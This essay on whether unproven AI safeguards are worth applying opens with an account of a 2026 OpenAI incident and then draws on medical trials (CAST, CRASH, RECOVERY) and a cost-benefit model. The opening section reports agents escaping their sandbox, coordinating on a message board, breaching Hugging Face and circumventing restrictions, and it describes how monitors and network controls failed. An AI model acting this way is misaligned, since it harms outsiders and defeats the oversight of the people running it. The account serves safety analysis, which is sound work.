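In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past their isolation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's two reports make it possible to follow the decisions:

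| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw disallowed internet access and an agent using an improvised message board | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not learn the significance of this |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to a hacking evaluation whose agents were exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
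| July 5 | An internal service had failed, and responders found that it had been compromised | They opened a security incident and took the service offline |
| July 5–7 | The responders knew which weaknesses the agents had just used | They made fixes, and the evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
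| July 19–20 | A new alert led to evidence that matched Hugging Face's | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and made the connection on July 20 |

OpenAI made its role public on July 21. Until then, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model. The agents had escaped the sandbox again on July 8, but anyone at OpenAI who checked the sandbox's record between then and July 19 would have found no known escape since the repairs.

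### What supported resuming?

On July 7, OpenAI had reasonable evidence that it had closed the routes it knew about. Its engineers had rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential, restricted the requests that agents could make and reported a flaw to the software's developer. The technical report records three attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. All three failed, but agents regained internet access about 35 hours later.

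To resume safely, OpenAI needed evidence that the agents could not find another route. The agents had just exploited a flaw OpenAI hadn't known about, which made it more likely that they would find a second. In its account of those two days, OpenAI describes repairs but no attempt to attack the rebuilt service with testers as capable as the agents. The company says it had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident. That may well be true, but by July the agents had shown that those tests were out of date.

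The May observation would have helped because it showed that agents had already reached the internet through a different weakness. That was a reason to trust a repair of the latest one less. OpenAI had also trained the model that later led the attack while the message board and the forbidden internet access were available. Rebuilding the service erased the messages but not what the model had learned from using them.

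This is easier to see in hindsight. The responders were dealing with an outage and had found a cause that seemed to explain it. But they had reason to wait even if they couldn't predict an attack on Hugging Face. A longer pause would have delayed OpenAI's research somewhat, while outsiders who had not agreed to the evaluations bore much of the risk of resuming. OpenAI now says that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

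The sandbox also had few other safeguards behind it. OpenAI had turned off several so that the evaluations would measure the models' full abilities, and the monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover these runs. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the same incident.

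Nobody outside OpenAI has published an assessment of the decision to resume. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does not cover OpenAI's own investigation process, its planned fixes or the earlier incidents during training. The report is good evidence about what the agents did, but not about whether the new controls would work.

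### The response in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while the company used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the two-week pause the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face incident was not the only reason for the new safeguards, because Astra's hacking ability had also triggered a commitment to pause.

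OpenAI required stronger sandboxes and redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet. It extended monitoring to all training and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. According to OpenAI, monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who may approve a restart, the decision that went wrong on July 7.

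The company said it had tested the controls by red-teaming its research environments during the pause, and that it was building tools that would let its own models attack the boundaries continuously. That answers part of the objection about weak testers. But in its August announcement, the company set no pass mark, such as how strong an attacker the controls would have to withstand, and for how long, before the largest run could start.

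The new controls failed within five weeks. On September 20, a model in training that should have had no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network controls and paused training again until it had confirmed the repair and done more red-teaming. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

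OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the rebuilt environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the subjects of the models' findings. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the next day that training had resumed. The attacks gave OpenAI better evidence than it had in July, because the attackers were much closer in ability to the models that the sandbox had to contain.

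### The long-running model

OpenAI was more careful with the model that posted to GitHub. It had allowed only limited, monitored internal use, so it could withdraw access when problems appeared. Its existing evaluations had missed these problems, and it built new ones from the failures it had observed. It also trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks and added a monitor that reviews the full sequence of actions and can pause the work. A monitor that checks one action at a time may miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but together get around a restriction.

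Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed.

This kind of test was missing on July 7, though it is fairly weak. OpenAI gives no figures for the test, and had designed the safeguards around the same failures it replayed. The company also notes that a replay may not reproduce the original misbehaviour, because models act partly at random and the rebuilt setting is imperfect. Even the severity ratings depended partly on luck. In one of the cases the safeguards missed, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before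 it ran.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and describing the failures in detail, but argues that a model that will circumvent its restrictions to finish a task is still misaligned after the restrictions are improved. The evaluations OpenAI built from past failures can show that those failures have become rarer, but they are much weaker evidence of what the model will do when it meets a new kind of obstacle.

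### Why use a sandbox that may fail?

Most failures inside a sandbox are mistakes, such as deleting the wrong files, running faulty code or sending a message to the wrong place, rather than planned escapes. Isolation limits the damage from these mistakes even if a skilled attacker could get out. A mediocre sandbox may be enough for models that stop when they meet an obstacle.

The July figures give limited support to this view. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluations. Roughly 1,200 joined the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Many of the others probably never tried to leave, so the sandbox can't be credited with containing all of them. The network controls blocked at least one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but that agent then found a way round them.

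A boundary also makes misbehaviour easier to notice, because a request to an outside website is a warning sign only if agents aren't allowed to use the internet. OpenAI had such warnings in May, in June and on July 5, and the sandbox would have been far more useful if someone had been required to stop the evaluations when they came. In July, the alert that exposed the agents came 11 days after they returned to the internet. In September, the warning took 15 minutes to arrive.

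A laboratory can measure how quickly an alarm is raised, though not the chance of an unknown escape. It can stage a forbidden connection at an unannounced time, then record how long the monitors take to report it and whether the run stops. OpenAI's August plan includes automated probes to check that controls are working. A full drill might have revealed that the shutdown was faulty before September 20, when OpenAI needed to use it.

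## What happened when medicine used untested treatments?

Doctors, like AI laboratories with unmeasured safeguards, have often had treatments that ought to help people in danger but had not been shown to. But medical researchers have frequently measured the effects of such treatments later, mainly through randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment and which get a placebo or ordinary care. Chance makes large groups alike in other respects, so a clear difference in deaths between them almost certainly comes from the treatment.

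### Heart-rhythm drugs and the CAST trial

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats, which come too early for the heart to fill properly. By the 1980s cardiologists knew that survivors with many extra beats were unusually likely to die suddenly, and drug companies had medicines that suppressed the beats. NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), by the cardiologist Mike Lauer, describes the inference that suppressing the beats should prevent sudden death. Doctors found this so convincing that they wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions.

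*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) recounts work by the philosopher Bennett Holman on how the drugs reached the market. Even Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the theory that extra heartbeats bring on sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies held a conference to decide what evidence the companies would have to produce. The chair had company funding, and most of the speakers favoured counting extra beats instead of deaths, which made trials cheaper. The FDA agreed, although several of its members acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee a benefit to patients.

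The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987. Many doctors thought it unethical because half the patients would go without drugs that these doctors believed obviously worked. The researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, but few or no symptoms. In 1,727 of them, one of three drugs suppressed the extra beats. The researchers then randomly assigned only those patients to stay on the drug or get a placebo. Everyone in this comparison had therefore already responded to a drug with fewer extra beats, which was the sign doctors relied on to judge that it worked.

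The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated for an average of ten months.

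Nobody could explain the deaths. Fainting, heart failure and nonfatal repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor watching for such problems as a warning would have seen nothing unusual.

Few people knew of an earlier warning. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 1980 trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, in which nine of 49 treated patients died, compared with one patient on placebo. The investigators attributed the difference to chance. The company dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results were not published until 1993.

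It is uncertain how many people the drugs killed in ordinary use. The writer Thomas Moore put the toll above American combat losses in Korea or Vietnam. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) compared sales of the drugs with national death rates from coronary disease. The rates fell steadily from 1982 to 1991 and did not rise temporarily as sales grew and then collapsed, and the paper ruled out a toll of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year. This is fair evidence against the highest estimates, but the new drugs did not expand the market, so many patients must have taken them in place of older ones. If the older drugs were also dangerous, as later trials suggested most drugs of this type were, the switch might not have shown up in national figures, even though a trial of about 1,500 people had found the new drugs dangerous.

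### Why the surrogate endpoint failed

The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, which researchers measured because deaths take longer to count. A simple equation shows what can go wrong:

ΔY = βΔS + γ

ΔS is the change a treatment causes in the surrogate, and ΔY is the change it causes in the outcome that matters. β is how much the outcome changes per unit of change in the surrogate. γ is the treatment's total effect on the outcome through other routes.

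The studies used to approve the drugs showed that ΔS was large. Doctors inferred β from the higher death rate among people with more extra beats. But a badly damaged heart might cause both the extra beats and the deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would save nobody. The approval studies were also too small and short to reveal γ. In CAST, the drugs' total effect was almost five extra deaths per 100 patients. If suppressing the beats prevented one death per 100, the drugs' other effects must have caused about six.

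*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial designers, explains how to validate a surrogate. Researchers have to show that patients with better surrogate measurements have better outcomes. They also have to show, across a series of trials that measured both, that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate have a larger effect on the outcome. Blood pressure has passed this second test, but extra heartbeats never did. Bone density also failed it. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists fluoride among the treatments that misled doctors, because it made bones denser while fractures increased.

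The evidence behind AI developers' test scores resembles the evidence on extra heartbeats in 1986, when doctors knew that heart attack patients who had them were more likely to die, but not whether suppressing them saved lives. A model that scores high on virology questions is plausibly more useful to an attacker, but nobody has measured, across a series of safeguards, both the change in test scores and the change in actual attacks.

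### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

Chemotherapy destroys bone marrow as well as cancer, which limits the dose a patient can survive. In the 1980s and 1990s, oncologists treating breast cancer tried to get around this by removing some of a woman's marrow, giving her doses that would otherwise have killed her, and then putting the marrow back. *Bone marrow transplantation*, from Testing Treatments, a website that explains medical trials to the public, quotes a newspaper account of the reasoning. A version of the procedure already worked for blood cancer, but there the cancer was in the marrow that doctors replaced.

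The first results looked good. *High-dose therapy*, a report on a 1994 medical meeting, describes women at Duke University whose breast cancer had come back and spread. The treatment killed 18% of them, but 20% were alive and free of disease after five years, an impressive result for patients with such poor prospects. But only women whose cancer had already shrunk under ordinary chemotherapy went on to a transplant, so the doctors had selected patients who were likely to do better anyway. The report stressed the need for randomised trials.

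Most women did not wait for the trials, and by the end of the 1990s more than 20,000 American women had had the treatment. Mayer (2005) writes in *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised* as a patient advocate who lost two friends after transplants. One of them had gone to court to make her insurer pay for a second transplant, and died six months later of the damage to her bone marrow. Mayer describes pressure from patients, newspapers, legislators and hospitals that needed to fill beds.

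This wide use delayed the evidence. A woman who could have a transplant outside a trial had little reason to join one that might assign her to ordinary chemotherapy. Testing Treatments reports that researchers expected to enrol about 1,000 women in two trials within three years, but it took seven. The trials needed about one woman for every 20 who had transplants. If women had transplants at an even rate through the decade, about 8,000 had one during the four years of delay. Meanwhile, supporters cited a small randomised trial whose favourable results turned out to be falsified.

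An American trial in women whose cancer had spread to other parts of the body avoided the flaw in the early results. The researchers first gave 553 women ordinary chemotherapy. Of the 310 who responded, they randomly assigned 110 to a transplant and 89 to continued ordinary chemotherapy. Three years later, about 68% of the transplant group and 62% of the comparison group had died, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

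Farquhar, Marjoribanks and colleagues reviewed the trials in metastatic disease in *High dose chemotherapy and autologous bone marrow or stem cell transplantation*. Women who had transplants went longer before their cancer got worse but did not live significantly longer, so delayed progression was another surrogate that failed to predict longer survival. The group's later review, *High-dose chemotherapy and autologous bone marrow or stem cell transplantation* (2016), covered earlier-stage cancer with a poor outlook. It found high-quality evidence that more women died from the treatment itself and that survival improved little or not at all.

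One American advocacy organisation, the National Breast Cancer Coalition, had refused to campaign for access without evidence. Mayer recalls that many people at the time thought its position was rigid and uncaring.

### Corticosteroids for head injury and the CRASH trial

For more than 30 years, doctors gave corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation, to people with serious head injuries. The brain swells after an injury, and because the skull cannot expand, the pressure can kill. Doctors knew that corticosteroids reduced swelling around brain tumours, and in a 1990 trial, a high dose appeared to help people with spinal injuries. In a mid-1990s survey, about two-thirds of American trauma centres reported using corticosteroids regularly for severe head injuries.

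Unlike the heart drugs, corticosteroids had been tested in trials that counted deaths, but the trials were small. A 1997 review pooled 13 of them, with about 2,000 patients. Its best estimate was roughly two fewer deaths per 100 patients, but the data were also compatible with about six fewer or two more.

The margin of error explains why such trials could not settle the matter. With n patients in each group and a death rate of p, the 95% margin on the difference between the groups is about:

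1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

If a fifth of patients die, 1,000 patients per group give a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than any effect the doctors hoped for. With 5,000 per group, the margin shrinks to 1.6 points.

The CRASH trial was large enough. It enrolled 10,008 adults at hospitals in 49 countries within eight hours of a head injury, and gave each a two-day infusion of either a corticosteroid or a placebo. Doctors entered a patient only if they were unsure whether the drug would help, which answered the ethical objection that CAST had faced. The organisers had planned for 20,000 patients but stopped halfway, in 2004, when the committee monitoring the results showed them the death figures. Within two weeks, 1,052 of 4,985 patients on the corticosteroid had died (21.1%), compared with 893 of 4,979 on placebo (17.9%). That is one extra death for about every 32 patients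 treated.

Chance alone would seldom make a rise of three deaths per 100 look like a fall of two. Flaws in the older trials, or unpublished unfavourable results, probably helped to mislead doctors. Doctors could not have discovered the mistake from experience. One who treated 50 such patients a year would have seen ten or eleven deaths with the drug and about nine without it, a difference smaller than the usual variation from year to year.

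### How often do established treatments fail?

These disasters are famous, so they cannot show how common such failures are. Researchers call it a medical reversal when a better trial finds that an established practice is no better than what it replaced or than doing less. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 randomised trials and found 396 reversals, or 13% of the trials.

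But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which could not be reversed because doctors had not yet adopted them. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, 24% were reversals. An earlier review of a single journal found 40%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established cancer practices, or 13%. Doctors had been using those 64 practices for a median of at least nine years.

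These figures cover only the practices that researchers chose to test, so none of them is the failure rate of all untested practices. Suppose that doctors use 1,000 untested practices and 100 of them are useless. If researchers become suspicious and test half of the useless ones, but only a tenth of the others, they will run 140 trials and find 50 failures. The reversal rate will be 36%, although only 10% of the practices are useless. The reversal rate can also be lower than the true failure rate, if the people who profit from a useless practice prevent a trial.

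The journals then choose what to publish, and a surprising reversal may appeal to editors. Some practices also appear more than once. Two of the 20 examples that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe in detail are trials of the same technique, bypass surgery on a beating heart. And a reversal may mean only that a treatment wasted money. In many of the 396 cases, patients who received the treatment did no worse than the others.

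The results for new treatments may be the better guide for an AI laboratory, since most safeguards have no long record of use. In the cancer review, about 46% of the 1,047 trials of new practices failed to show the benefit the researchers were looking for, compared with 14% of the trials of established practices. Each new treatment had a plausible rationale and usually some early results, or nobody would have funded the trial. This is a reason to give little weight to a safeguard's rationale alone, though these trials too are a selected group and cancer is a difficult disease.

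### What waiting costs

People have also died because doctors were cautious about using a treatment that worked. Streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, reduces deaths after a heart attack. In 1992, Joseph Lau and colleagues combined the results of its trials in order of publication. They found that by 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had given statistically convincing evidence that the drug cut the odds of death by about a quarter. Over the next 15 years, researchers ran 25 more trials with over 34,000 patients, many of whom did not get the drug. Most doctors did not use it routinely until the late 1980s.

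That delay came from a failure to combine existing evidence. With AIDS, patients were dying while the first trials were still running. In 1986, researchers testing the drug AZT stopped their trial early because 19 of 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of 145 on the drug. Such a trial produces knowledge that helps other patients, but those on placebo can die for lack of the drug.

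AIDS activists in the late 1980s argued that people with a fatal disease should be able to decide whether to take an unproven drug, since someone who will die before a trial ends gains nothing from its result. They also argued that trials would produce better evidence if people could get the drugs without joining, because those who did join would have less reason to cheat. Desperate participants had their pills analysed to find out whether they were on placebo, and some shared their drugs with other participants, which blurred the difference between the groups.

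The transplants for breast cancer are evidence against that last argument, because patients could get them outside the trials, which left the trials short of participants. Mayer makes this point against the Abigail Alliance, a group founded by relatives of cancer patients. The group wanted companies to be able to sell drugs to patients with no alternatives after only the first phase of testing, and maintained that this would not interfere with later trials. Some AIDS activists changed their minds. In 1994, members of the Treatment Action Group asked the FDA not to approve a new HIV drug, saquinavir, until the manufacturer had run a larger trial.

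### Accelerated approval

The activists' campaign led to a compromise, which the FDA calls accelerated approval. Under rules that took effect in the early 1990s, a company can sell a drug for a life-threatening illness based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, but must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit.

The people designing tests for AIDS drugs knew about CAST. *SURROGATE ENDPOINTS FOR AIDS DRUGS*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports the statistician Thomas Fleming's warning that the heart drugs had suppressed the surrogate while harming survival. The most promising surrogate for AIDS, a patient's count of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys), had a mixed record. In the Concorde trial of 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms, those who started AZT at once had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but after three years their survival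 was no better. A few years later, surrogate measures helped a much better class of drugs reach patients quickly. Combinations that included these drugs cut the US death rate from HIV by almost half between 1996 and 1997. Waiting several more years for full survival data would have led to tens of thousands more deaths.

Companies were often slow to complete the confirmatory trials they had agreed to run for cancer drugs. Mayer describes an FDA meeting in 2003 on seven cancer drugs whose makers had not completed these trials. Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they may not get it. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014) complain that companies have a history of shirking these trials, in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*.

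Haslam and colleagues cite a finding that the FDA or the companies withdrew only 5% of cancer drugs with accelerated approval after later data came in. The other 95% can include drugs whose confirmatory trials are years late, so the low withdrawal rate does not show that they work. In a stricter count in 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs that had held accelerated approval for more than five years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval.

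A drug can fail a confirmatory trial and still help some patients. The FDA approved gefitinib for lung cancer after tumours shrank in about 10% of patients in small trials. A large trial then found no survival benefit, and the FDA restricted the drug to people it was already helping. Meanwhile, other researchers had found that most of the patients who responded had a particular mutation in their tumours. The benefit to this minority didn't show up in the large trial's average result.

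### Contradicted, unproven and aspiring practices

Prasad and Ioannidis argue that the right response to a doubtful practice depends on what is known about it. Doctors should stop using contradicted practices, which the best trials have found ineffective or harmful on balance. Researchers should test unproven practices, which are in use without enough evidence either way, starting with those that are expensive or have documented harms. Aspiring practices are new, so regulators and insurers can restrict them before they spread.

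Acting early matters because doctors rarely give up a practice easily. In 2007, a large trial found that stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, worked no better than good drug treatment for people with stable chest pain. Stenting fell by 13% the next month, but by 2010 it had returned to its earlier level. In another case, two trials found no benefit from having hospital staff wear gowns and gloves when treating patients with resistant bacteria, but supporters still argued for keeping the practice unless someone proved it harmful.

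Insurers handled a stent for arteries in the brain much better. The FDA allowed its use in 2005 after a single study with no comparison group. The next year Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people, announced that it would pay for the procedure only in a randomised trial, and it kept to this when the manufacturer objected. In the trial, published in 2011, 14.7% of patients with the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those on drug treatment. Only a few hundred Americans had received the stent, while tens of thousands of people had taken some treatments that were about as dangerous. The difference was that patients could hardly get the stent without contributing to the evidence.

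The categories fit some AI safeguards. Unlearning in open-weight models is close to a contradicted practice, and controls that nobody has checked are unproven. A safeguard whose effect cannot yet be measured fits less well, because Prasad and Ioannidis's remedy for an unproven practice is a trial, and nobody yet knows what trial would test it.

### RECOVERY, a trial run during an emergency

In early 2020, doctors had no proven treatment for COVID-19 and thousands of patients were dying. Many doctors prescribed hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that had stopped the virus in laboratory dishes, and the FDA authorised its emergency use in March. Meanwhile, the World Health Organization advised against routine use of corticosteroids, partly because it feared they would weaken patients' defences.

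British researchers launched the RECOVERY trial that month. They made it easy to enrol patients because hospital staff had no spare time. A doctor entered a few details on a website, and a computer randomly assigned the patient to ordinary care or one of several treatments. The researchers mainly counted deaths within 28 days. They could drop or add a treatment without starting another trial, and several treatments shared the same comparison group. During the first wave, around 15% of COVID-19 patients in British hospitals took part.

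| Treatment | Deaths within 28 days, treated | Deaths within 28 days, ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone (a corticosteroid) | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Tocilizumab (an arthritis drug) | 31% | 35% |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Lopinavir–ritonavir (an HIV drug) | 23% | 22% |
| Convalescent plasma | 24% | 24% |

The first two treatments saved lives and the other three did not. The researchers had results for hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in June, less than 100 days after the first patient joined. Expert opinion in March had been wrong about both. Dexamethasone helped patients on ventilators most, cutting their death rate from 41.4% to 29.3%. Patients who didn't need oxygen seemed to get no benefit and may have done slightly worse.

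Corticosteroids were expected to calm a dangerous inflammation in both head injuries and Covid, but they had killed people with head injuries. Doctors could not have worked out from the theory which group would benefit. RECOVERY also suggests that an emergency can leave time for a trial. The trial gave thousands of patients early access to dexamethasone, before anyone knew that it worked. But it could show a difference quickly only because about a quarter of the patients died within a month.

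### How far the comparison with AI holds

The result of a medical trial can stay useful for a long time because diseases don't deliberately adapt to treatments. The result of CRASH is still a sound guide to treating head injuries. Bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics, but by chance mutation and selection, usually over years. Attackers, however, read about a new classifier and look for a way round it, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested by adapting their attacks to them. Even a perfect trial of a jailbreak defence would therefore measure only how well it worked against attackers in the month of the trial.

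A trial result can also mislead when people apply it too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a reappraisal of one of the drugs in CAST, argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to people with heart conditions the trial did not include. AI developers face the same problem each time they replace a model, which they do often, because a safeguard tested on the old model may work differently on the new one.

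The two cases also differ in consent. A woman who chose a transplant took most of the risk herself, even if doctors and newspapers had given her false hopes. The people at risk from a misused model have no part in the decision to release it, and Hugging Face had not agreed to OpenAI's hacking evaluations. The activists' argument that people may gamble with their own lives therefore does not justify a laboratory gambling with other people's. But the lack of consent matters mainly to the decision to release the model. Once a laboratory has made that decision, outsiders would presumably prefer an uncertain safeguard to none, unless the safeguard makes someone more careless.

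A useless safeguard probably does less direct harm than the treatments in the medical cases did. Encainide killed patients by acting on their hearts, whereas a classifier that stops no attackers wastes some computing power and refuses some harmless requests. Safeguards that alter the model itself, such as unlearning and steering, are more like drugs, because they may have the kind of unsuspected effect that γ represents.

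Drug companies and AI companies have similar incentives. The drug companies helped choose the test for their heart drugs, and AI companies largely choose the tests for their own safeguards. In the cancer review, industry at least partly funded 41% of the reversal studies, compared with about 78% of cancer trials overall. Companies may not want to pay for research that could discredit a treatment they already sell.

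AI researchers do have one large advantage, which is that they can copy a model. For any patient, there is one outcome with the treatment, Y(1), and another without it, Y(0). A doctor sees only one of them. A trial therefore needs thousands of patients to estimate the average difference:

average effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

A laboratory can give the same request to a model with a safeguard and to an identical copy without it, and observe both outcomes. It can repeat this millions of times without hurting anyone or needing consent. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar comparison by training models that differed in little except the data filter. No medical trial has a comparison group so well matched. Unlike a patient's heart, however, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested.

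Testing a safeguard on copies of a model shows how it changes the model's answers, but those answers are only a surrogate for what attackers do with them. CAST and CRASH settled their questions because deaths were common enough to count. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations of some risky type leads to a serious attack, and a safeguard halves that rate. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 470,000 such conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have to find out which conversations led to attacks, and they would have to leave half of the conversations unprotected. AI researchers can still borrow methods from medical trials to study mild harms that happen often enough to count.

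## When is an unproven safeguard worth applying?

A laboratory can't run a trial to find out whether a safeguard prevents a rare catastrophe, so it has to decide whether to apply the safeguard without knowing whether it works. People make a similar decision when they buy a smoke alarm. They don't know whether there will ever be a fire, or whether the alarm would wake them in time, but the alarm is cheap and a fire could kill them.

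### The precautionary case

A safeguard may work even if there is no evidence that it does. If the available tests are too weak to show how much harm a classifier prevents, they will be inconclusive even for an excellent one, so a laboratory that insists on proof will leave out excellent classifiers along with useless ones.

Waiting for proof is also risky, because people can misuse a model while researchers look for a better test. A similar delay harmed heart attack patients during the years when most doctors did not use streptokinase. And if a safeguard has few drawbacks, it needs only a modest chance of working to be worth applying. This reasoning is strongest when the harm would be permanent, as in a pandemic, and the safeguard's drawbacks are easy to reverse. For example, a company that finds its classifier refusing too many harmless requests can adjust it the following week.

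The precautionary principle in environmental law is a well-known version of the argument. Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty shall ...".

This wording rules out one excuse for delay, but it does not require governments to take every proposed precaution. A measure also has to be cost-effective, and to judge that, a government needs some idea of how much the measure will achieve. A laboratory with an unmeasured safeguard lacks this information, so it needs a way to reason from rough guesses.

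### Sunstein's objection

Some versions of the precautionary principle are much stronger. In 1998, scientists, officials, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, declared that people who propose a risky activity should have to prove it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong versions like this give no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids them all.

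A strict precautionary rule would forbid all three of the following choices for an AI laboratory, because each could do harm. If the laboratory releases a model with an unproven classifier, someone may get past the classifier and build a weapon. If it makes the classifier stricter, the model may refuse to help a virologist who is working on a vaccine. If it withholds the model, the virologist gets no help from it either.

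Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance because people notice only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and may think about how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is. It is easier to imagine a pandemic that someone starts with a chatbot's help than a vaccine that arrives a year late because a model refused to answer questions, and the people who die during the delay will never know what caused it. Companies may have the opposite bias, since they see customers' complaints about refusals every day but may never hear of an attack that a classifier prevented.

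The objection defeats the rule that one should always take precautions, but not the case for particular precautions such as smoke alarms. Sunstein accepts that spending money to guard against a small chance of disaster can make sense, as buying insurance does. To decide whether a safeguard is worth applying, a laboratory has to compare the risks of applying it with the risks of leaving it out.

### A model of the decision

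Suppose a laboratory has already decided to release a model and is considering one more safeguard. Let p be the probability of a serious harm over some period without the safeguard, and let L be the size of the loss. The laboratory's credence that the safeguard works, meaning how likely it thinks this is, is q. If the safeguard works, it removes a fraction r of the risk. Its cost, c, includes the computing power it uses and the legitimate requests it blocks. The safeguard is worth applying if:

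pLqr > c

For example, let p be 1%, L 1,000, q 0.3 and r 0.5. The units could be millions of dollars, as long as L and c use the same ones. Then:

0.01 × 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5

Without the safeguard, the laboratory expects a loss of 10. The safeguard would halve that loss if it worked, but the laboratory gives it only a 30% chance of working. Its expected benefit is therefore 1.5, so the laboratory should apply it if the cost is 1 but not if the cost is 2.

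The same formula gives the lowest credence that would justify a safeguard:

q > c / (pLr)

In the example, a safeguard that costs 0.5 is worth applying if it has at least a 10% chance of working, and one that costs 0.1 needs only a 2% chance. These thresholds put numbers on the precautionary argument for low-cost safeguards.

Nobody knows the values of these quantities for a catastrophe, but a laboratory can check whether its decision would change within the range it finds plausible. If q could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6, the benefit in the example lies between 0.25 and 3. A safeguard that costs 0.1 is worth applying throughout that range, and one that costs 5 is never worth applying. The laboratory needs a better estimate only if the cost falls between 0.25 and 3. In practice the range of possible benefits will be much wider, because an estimate of p for a rare disaster could easily be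 wrong by a factor of ten.

One objection to this kind of calculation is that a large enough loss seems to justify almost any safeguard. If L is a million instead of 1,000, a safeguard with a one in 1,000 chance of working has an expected benefit of 5. But a laboratory has limited staff and computing power, so it has to compare safeguards and choose those that achieve the most with those resources. It also has to consider that an untested safeguard may do harm.

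### A safeguard that may do harm

Let w be the probability that the safeguard makes matters worse, and s the fraction by which it then raises the risk. The condition becomes:

pL(qr − ws) > c

If there is a 10% chance that the safeguard raises the risk by half, the benefit in the example falls from 1.5 to 1. If the chance is 30%, the expected harm cancels the expected good, and the safeguard isn't worth applying even if it is free.

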